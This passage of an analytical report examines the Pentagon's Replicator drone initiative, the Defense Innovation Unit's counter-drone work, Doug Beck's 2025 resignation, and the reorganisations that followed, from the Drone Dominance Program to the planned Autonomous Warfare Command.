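Late funding is only part of the explanation. Earlier funding would have let companies start sooner, but Allen's figures imply that the Pentagon had already ordered thousands of systems by June 2025, so the immediate problem was getting companies to make and deliver them.

Production started from a very low level. Kumar recalled that AeroVironment had been making the Switchblade 600, one of the initiative's most mature products, only in single digits, though she did not say over what period. Hicks and Sherman also mention reports that high winds and wildfires in southern California shut down some of the company's production and supplies for weeks. Kumar acknowledged that some of the riskier products had not achieved everything they needed to within two years.

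Testing also slowed the work. Haley and colleagues found that the military had built most of its test ranges for crewed vehicles. Drone tests often need approval from civil aviation authorities, and rules against disrupting other users' signals limit tests with jammed radio or GPS. The Navy's test areas are usually calmer than the waters where its boats would fight. These limits made it harder to check that products met contract requirements.

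According to the Harvard study, the largest obstacle DIU faced was resistance from the services, which grew when they learned how much of the cost they would bear. Hicks had kept the plan within a small group so that opponents could not weaken it before the launch. The secrecy helped her start quickly but left the services less time to prepare. A drone is of little use until a service has trained operators, arranged repairs and decided how to use it. DIU reduced the opposition by choosing products that the services already wanted.

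The effect of the change of administration in January 2025 is harder to assess. *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported on doubts about the initiative that month. But the new Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, did not oppose it, and in June he told the Senate that it had made "enormous strides". The departures of Hicks and Kumar early in 2025 may have mattered more, since people interviewed for the Harvard study considered Hicks's personal attention essential.

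Hicks and Sherman say that Replicator was on track when they left office on 20 January. This claim serves their interests, since it would place any failure after their tenure. By that date the boats had only just completed their prototype stage, and DIU had announced the software companies two months earlier. The initiative may have been on its internal schedule, but much of the hardest work remained.

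### What a billion dollars could buy

Even if everything had arrived on time, the budget would have kept the number of drones modest. If a Switchblade 600 costs about $100,000, the whole $1 billion would buy at most 10,000 of them, with nothing left for boats, software or upkeep. Kumar said American drones cost $150,000 to $200,000, which would reduce the total further. The last column matters because Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, wrote in April 2025 that Replicator had spent only $500 million.

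| Assumed price per drone | Most that $1 billion would buy | Most that $500 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| $150,000 | 6,700 | 3,300 |
| $200,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

Replicator could therefore field "multiple thousands" of drones, but only if it spent most of its money on those at the cheaper end of this range. It could not match Ukraine's output. Allen put the price of a Ukrainian first-person-view drone at about $1,000, so the same billion dollars would buy a million of them, though few could reach a target in the Taiwan Strait from an American base.

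A better comparison is a long-range attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, which Kumar said her colleagues had started to work on. US Central Command has since sent a squadron of such drones, known as LUCAS, to the Middle East. Kumar put the target price at $10,000 to $50,000 each, so $1 billion would buy between 20,000 and 100,000. Replicator could have bought many more drones if it had started with this kind of design, but no American company was making one in quantity in 2023.

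### The case for Replicator and its critics

Replicator's defenders say its main achievement was changing how the services buy. Allen thinks the largest effect was on the Navy, which used DIU's process to find new makers of uncrewed boats and the software to coordinate them. He expects the Navy will probably have the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. That is a forecast by someone who worked on the project, but the boat contracts do show the Navy buying from new suppliers through a faster process.

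The evidence on suppliers is fairly strong. By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30, with more than 50 subcontractors. About three-quarters of the companies that won awards were not traditional defence contractors. It is less clear how many could survive without further orders. Kumar said the quantities had been too small to test the supply chains needed for a purchase of hundreds of thousands of drones.

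Hicks and Sherman also argue that Replicator made much larger programmes possible. They estimate that the 2025 reconciliation law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator bought. In November 2025 the Army said it hoped to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Replicator may have helped, but the war in Ukraine gave Congress and the Army ample reason to spend more on drones anyway. Replicator deserves more credit for the boats and the Army's company-level drones, to which DIU directly contributed money and staff.

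Other critics doubted that the Pentagon had bought the right things. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the systems could fly far enough to help Indo-Pacific Command and cope with the region's weather. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads the command, had warned against relying too heavily on short-range drones in a theatre some 8,000 miles across. Allen's favourite success story was an Army brigade that had just shown its drones to Hegseth in Poland. The brigade had owned no modern drones a year earlier, and in exercises they became some of its most lethal weapons. Its staff then spent about an hour listing what DIU and the Army still had to fix. This is good evidence that the drones were useful on land, but little evidence of how they would perform in a war over Taiwan.

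Secrecy also caused problems. Members of Congress complained that they had too little information to judge the initiative, and some company executives called it disorganised and confusing. Hicks wanted China to know the aim and the deadline but not which weapons to prepare for. DIU pressed her to announce more of the systems because companies and investors needed to see that the Pentagon was buying. The secrecy rules conflicted with Beck's argument that visible demand would attract private money.

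Hicks and Sherman report that Chinese state television devoted programmes to Replicator, one of which showed Hicks as a hologram. Chinese commentators also dismissed the initiative as a fantasy, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Replicator made China's leaders more cautious about Taiwan.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

When the two years ended, the Pentagon moved Replicator 1 from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command. Congress had just provided the initiative's delayed $500 million. In December 2025 Paparo said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his command was using it in secret live exercises. He thought progress had sped up in recent months. Breaking Defense reported at the time that the group was looking at larger drones.

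Hegseth has since given the Pentagon's leaders more direct control over drones. In July 2026 he created a new drone office and gave it powers that had belonged to the services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). Hicks had left those powers with the services, hoping they would learn to buy differently. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*).

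## Counter-drone work, Beck's resignation and the unit afterwards

Austin announced in a memo of 27 September 2024 that Replicator would next work on defence against small drones, according to the Congressional Research Service. Beck's unit led this second effort, Replicator 2, for less than a year. In the last week of August 2025, Beck resigned and Hegseth moved the counter-drone work to a new task force.

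### Cheap drones and expensive defences

Beck told Congress on 1 May 2025 that many of the drones threatening US forces cost a few hundred dollars, while the military was shooting them down with weapons that cost millions and were hard to make and replace. An attacker could therefore use up the defenders' supply at little expense, he said.

Beck was comparing the cheapest drones with some of the most expensive weapons. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars cannot fly far enough to threaten most warships, and the long-range attack drones that can reach them often cost tens of thousands. Even so, a $2 million missile costs 40 times as much as a $50,000 drone. Firing the missile may be worthwhile if it saves a ship and its crew, but missiles can still run out.

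Replicator 2 was mainly meant to protect important sites in the United States, along with some bases overseas. Stopping drones at home is risky as well as costly. Missiles or gunfire that miss a drone can land in a nearby town, as can wreckage from a drone that is hit. Jamming can also disrupt signals that civilians use.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

Beck divided the defence of a base into three steps. The first was to detect drones earlier by adding cheap sensors to the expensive systems that guard particular points. He listed low-cost radar, microphones, receivers that pick up radio and mobile-phone signals, and public and commercial data. A base needs a mixture because each type misses some drones. For example, a receiver cannot find a drone that sends no radio signal, such as one steered through a fibre-optic cable.

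In the second step, AI would combine this information to help operators choose a weapon. Beck thought commercial companies clearly led in this kind of software. Cheap sensors make the software more necessary because they are likely to also pick up birds and hobbyists' drones.

The last step was to stop the drone with a weapon that suited both the target and the surroundings. Beck saw the greatest opportunity in "low-collateral" weapons, which do little damage to anything but the drone. Many small companies were developing them alongside the established manufacturers.

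A counter-drone project that DIU began with Special Operations Command led to a Marine Corps contract worth up to $642 million for defending bases, and DIU's own production agreement supplied the Marines from 2022 until that contract was ready. In May 2025 DIU was due to send sensors, electronic countermeasures and an interceptor designed to limit collateral damage to a Southern Command site for a trial. Even so, Beck told Congress that the Pentagon was "still very far" from meeting the threat.

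### Why Replicator 2 was harder

Replicator 1 had one main customer, Indo-Pacific Command, and a public target of thousands of systems. For counter-drone work, Beck mentioned four other combatant commands in his testimony, as well as the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. DIU was driving an initiative in an area that a joint counter-drone office and the Pentagon's acquisition office already led.

Counter-drone work also had no obvious numerical target. A hundred interceptors might protect one base well and be useless at another, because an airfield beside a city needs different weapons from a remote depot. The useful measure is how many sites can stop a realistic attack, but this is much harder to count, and harder to publish without helping an attacker.

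The schedule also started late. Austin planned to request money in the fiscal 2026 budget and improve protection within 24 months of Congress approving the money. Fiscal 2026 began in October 2025, after Beck had left, so Replicator 2 is poor evidence of how quickly he could deliver.

### Joint Interagency Task Force 401

On 27 August 2025, two days after Beck's departure, Hegseth signed a memo that moved Replicator 2's resources into Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a new Army-led organisation that became the Pentagon's lead for defence against small drones. There was a good practical case for putting one organisation in charge, and the timing does not show that the move was connected to Beck's departure.

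The task force announced the first Replicator 2 purchase on 11 January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's memo. Replicator 1 had made its first deliveries in under nine months. The purchase was probably Fortem Technologies' DroneHunter F700, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the systems the Pentagon has reportedly chosen. The F700 is a drone that catches other drones in a net, which fits Beck's preference for weapons that are safer to use near civilians.

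Little public evidence shows how many bases are better protected as a result. DefenseScoop reported in October 2026 that AI agents were informing the task force's purchasing plans after Falcon Peak, a counter-drone exercise. It also reported that Hegseth had issued a new directive to speed up the work, which suggests he was dissatisfied with the pace.

### The resignation

Beck left on Monday 25 August 2025. DefenseScoop's *Doug Beck resigns as DIU director* confirmed the resignation and said his name was gone from the unit's leadership page by late afternoon. Raw Story's *Another sudden resignation rocks Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon* quotes Politico, which broke the news and reported that Beck said in a goodbye email that Monday would be his last day. Defense One's *DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech* says he submitted his resignation on Friday, presumably 22 August,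 three days before he left.

No one gave an official reason. DIU declined to comment, and C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns* (2025) called the circumstances unclear.

The claim that Beck resigned because of political pressure comes from unnamed Pentagon sources who spoke to Defense One. The outlet also cited a Reuters report that Pentagon officials had raised concerns about his donations to Democrats. Officials told Defense One that many people expected the administration to ask Beck to leave eventually because he had taken the job under President Biden. One said he had hoped to stay. Breaking Defense's *Doug Beck out as DIU chief* (2025) reports that rumours of his departure had circulated since the start of the Trump administration.

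These accounts are consistent, but they may share some sources. They do not establish whether anyone asked Beck to resign, or how much the donations mattered. A policy dispute seems a less likely cause. In March 2025 Hegseth had told the services to make more use of the streamlined contracts that DIU favoured, and in July he gave brigade commanders more power to buy drones. Republican lawmakers also broadly supported Beck's work.

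### Who DIU answers to

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, became acting director. Albon wrote that the appointment could signal a return to the pre-2023 structure, in which DIU was part of Michael's office. Michael quickly said that the unit would stay independent and report directly to Hegseth, and that he would serve only until the Pentagon found a permanent director (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon tech chief says DIU will continue to report to SECDEF*).

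In January 2026 Hegseth put Michael in charge of a single "innovation ecosystem" made up of DIU and five other organisations. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced that Owen West would be its next director and that it was now a "field activity", which gave it a more permanent place in the Pentagon. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* describes DIU as "operationally aligned" under the chief technology officer. At a House hearing in May, Michael went further, saying the overhaul had brought DIU "under my purview", according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*.

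West, a Marine Corps veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, told the same hearing that Michael set the strategy while DIU kept its operational independence. He noted in his written statement that the director was still by law a principal staff assistant to the Secretary. DIU had therefore kept its formal access to Hegseth, but Michael now had a strong say in its priorities, a constraint Beck had not worked under.

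West ran the unit from March to October 2026, then took a leave of absence to lead the drone office that Hegseth had created in July. His deputy, the former venture investor Travis Metz, became acting director. *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that Metz reports directly to Hegseth and that DIU sits "in the same place" as before. It remains unclear how far Metz can depart from Michael's strategy.

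### The 2025 acquisition overhaul

Hegseth applied several of DIU's methods to the whole Pentagon. In November 2025 he abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the slow process for approving military requirements, which officials had tried to bypass with Replicator. He planned to replace it with three decision forums and a fund for buying promising products immediately. Under his new strategy, the Pentagon is to buy software by default through commercial solutions openings and other transactions, as DIU does.

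Beck welcomed the overhaul in his first public comments since leaving. He told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "a clear indication of how serious the secretary and his team are" about changing how the Pentagon buys, and that he looked forward to seeing it happen. The overhaul is good evidence that Beck's methods had support in both parties. But DIU had used them mostly for prototypes and fairly small orders, so the overhaul doesn't show that they work at a much larger scale.

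### The Drone Dominance Program

DIU's clearest successor to Replicator 1 is the Drone Dominance Program, which it runs with other Pentagon offices. The program began in February 2026 with $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months, or about $730 million a year, compared with Replicator's planned $500 million. The money came from the 2025 reconciliation law, so the companies knew from the start that it was available.

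Companies compete in four rounds, called Gauntlets. Experienced drone operators from the services design the tests and judge the results, often after only two hours of preparation on an unfamiliar drone. Each round requires better drones, in larger numbers and at lower prices. The Pentagon promises to buy the drones that succeed, which gives companies a reason to invest in production and helps them raise money.

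The first round involved more than 300 flights. Of the 25 finalists, 23 were start-ups or new to defence work. Five Ukrainian companies took part, and the winner used drones with fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. West said several American companies planned to add the technology before the next round.

Unlike Replicator, Drone Dominance was already funded when it began, and it buys drones in rounds, which reduces the risk of stockpiling ones that soon become obsolete. The programme does less to solve the problem of distance in the Pacific, because a drone that trails a cable can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

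West overstated how new the programme was. He told Congress that a year earlier the Pentagon "didn't have a weaponized drone program", but Replicator had been buying Switchblades and armed Altius drones since 2024. He may have meant small first-person-view drones, for which the claim is more plausible. He also said the Pentagon's latest budget request included about $54 billion for autonomous systems, more than a hundred times Replicator's annual budget.

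### What West kept and what he dropped

At the hearing, West credited his predecessors with largely bringing the military and technology entrepreneurs together. He kept much of what Beck had built but narrowed the unit's work.

| Under Beck | By 2026 |
|---|---|
| DIU staff work inside combatant commands | Kept, with staff at six commands |
| A service must want the product | Kept, with a military deputy and a new team to work with the services |
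| Companies compete to solve a stated problem | Kept, with about 20 competitions by mid-May |
| DIU buys software to coordinate drones separately | Enlarged, with a $100 million prize competition |
| DIU manages the Blue UAS list of approved drones | Handed to the Defense Contract Management Agency |
| AI has its own portfolio | Dropped, with AI to be part of all projects |

In July 2026 West reduced the unit's seven portfolios to three, as DefenseScoop's *DIU reshaping its tech priorities and portfolio teams under new leadership* reported. One covers drones and autonomous warfare, another covers "kill webs", the networks that connect sensors to weapons, and the third covers "10x" technologies, which are meant to bring very large improvements in price, speed or performance. AI, cyber, energy, space and human systems lost their separate portfolios.

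Beck chose projects for their value in deterring or winning a major war. West concentrates on speed, scale and lethality, and wants to reduce the "cost per kill", the amount the military spends to destroy each target. This measure is useful for comparing attack drones but poorly suited to judging reconnaissance or planning software such as Thunderforge. It also cannot measure deterrence, because no targets are destroyed when deterrence succeeds.

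West told Congress that the only transition that counts is technology in the hands of troops. This is stricter than the standard DIU used under Beck, when it counted any production contract as a transition. If DIU published its results by West's standard, that would answer much of GAO's criticism, but West gave no such figures in his statement.

West also put more effort into removing obstacles that remain after a company wins a contract. Start-ups often lack security clearances, secure rooms for classified work, permission to run software on military networks and access to test ranges. DIU had begun working on these problems before West arrived, and under West it planned to offer help with them as a package. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) covers the part meant for start-ups.

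### Critics in industry and the services

An anonymous senior defence industry source told The Washington Times that some of the services disliked DIU, that it was biased towards Silicon Valley, and that its "deliverables have been lacking". The source may have worked for a competitor of the companies DIU favoured, and the article quotes no serving officer saying that the services disliked the unit.

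Other people in the same article strongly disagreed and pointed to more than 100 products that the services were fielding at scale. They gave no quantities, so the figure does not settle the argument. According to West's statement, DIU has awarded prototype contracts in 37 states and the District of Columbia. This weakens the charge of a Silicon Valley bias but does not show where most of the money went.

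There is stronger evidence for a milder criticism, that DIU was better at finding and testing products than at getting the services to pay for them. Some of the newspaper's sources blamed part of Replicator's delay on DIU's preference for new companies whose products were still prototypes. A former official said that DIU had to buy drones itself during the change of administration because the services were buying fewer. West, who had good reason to defend the unit, told Congress that it had to "do a better job" of connecting with the services so that successful prototypes had a budget.

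### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to reduce that dependence on the services. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", which most combatant commands lack, so that the people who use drones would also have much more control over buying them. In his memo of 30 September, Hegseth calls for a "repeatable procurement system" that can adapt during combat (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). Hicks had given Replicator almost the same aim three years earlier.

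Each service will still set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The services will also have to create careers for drone specialists, which there was no time to do under Replicator.

West is leading the preparations, known as Project Agincourt, with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two issued a timetable on 30 November. They plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October.

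A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. That would let the work start on time, but a later Secretary could take those powers back.
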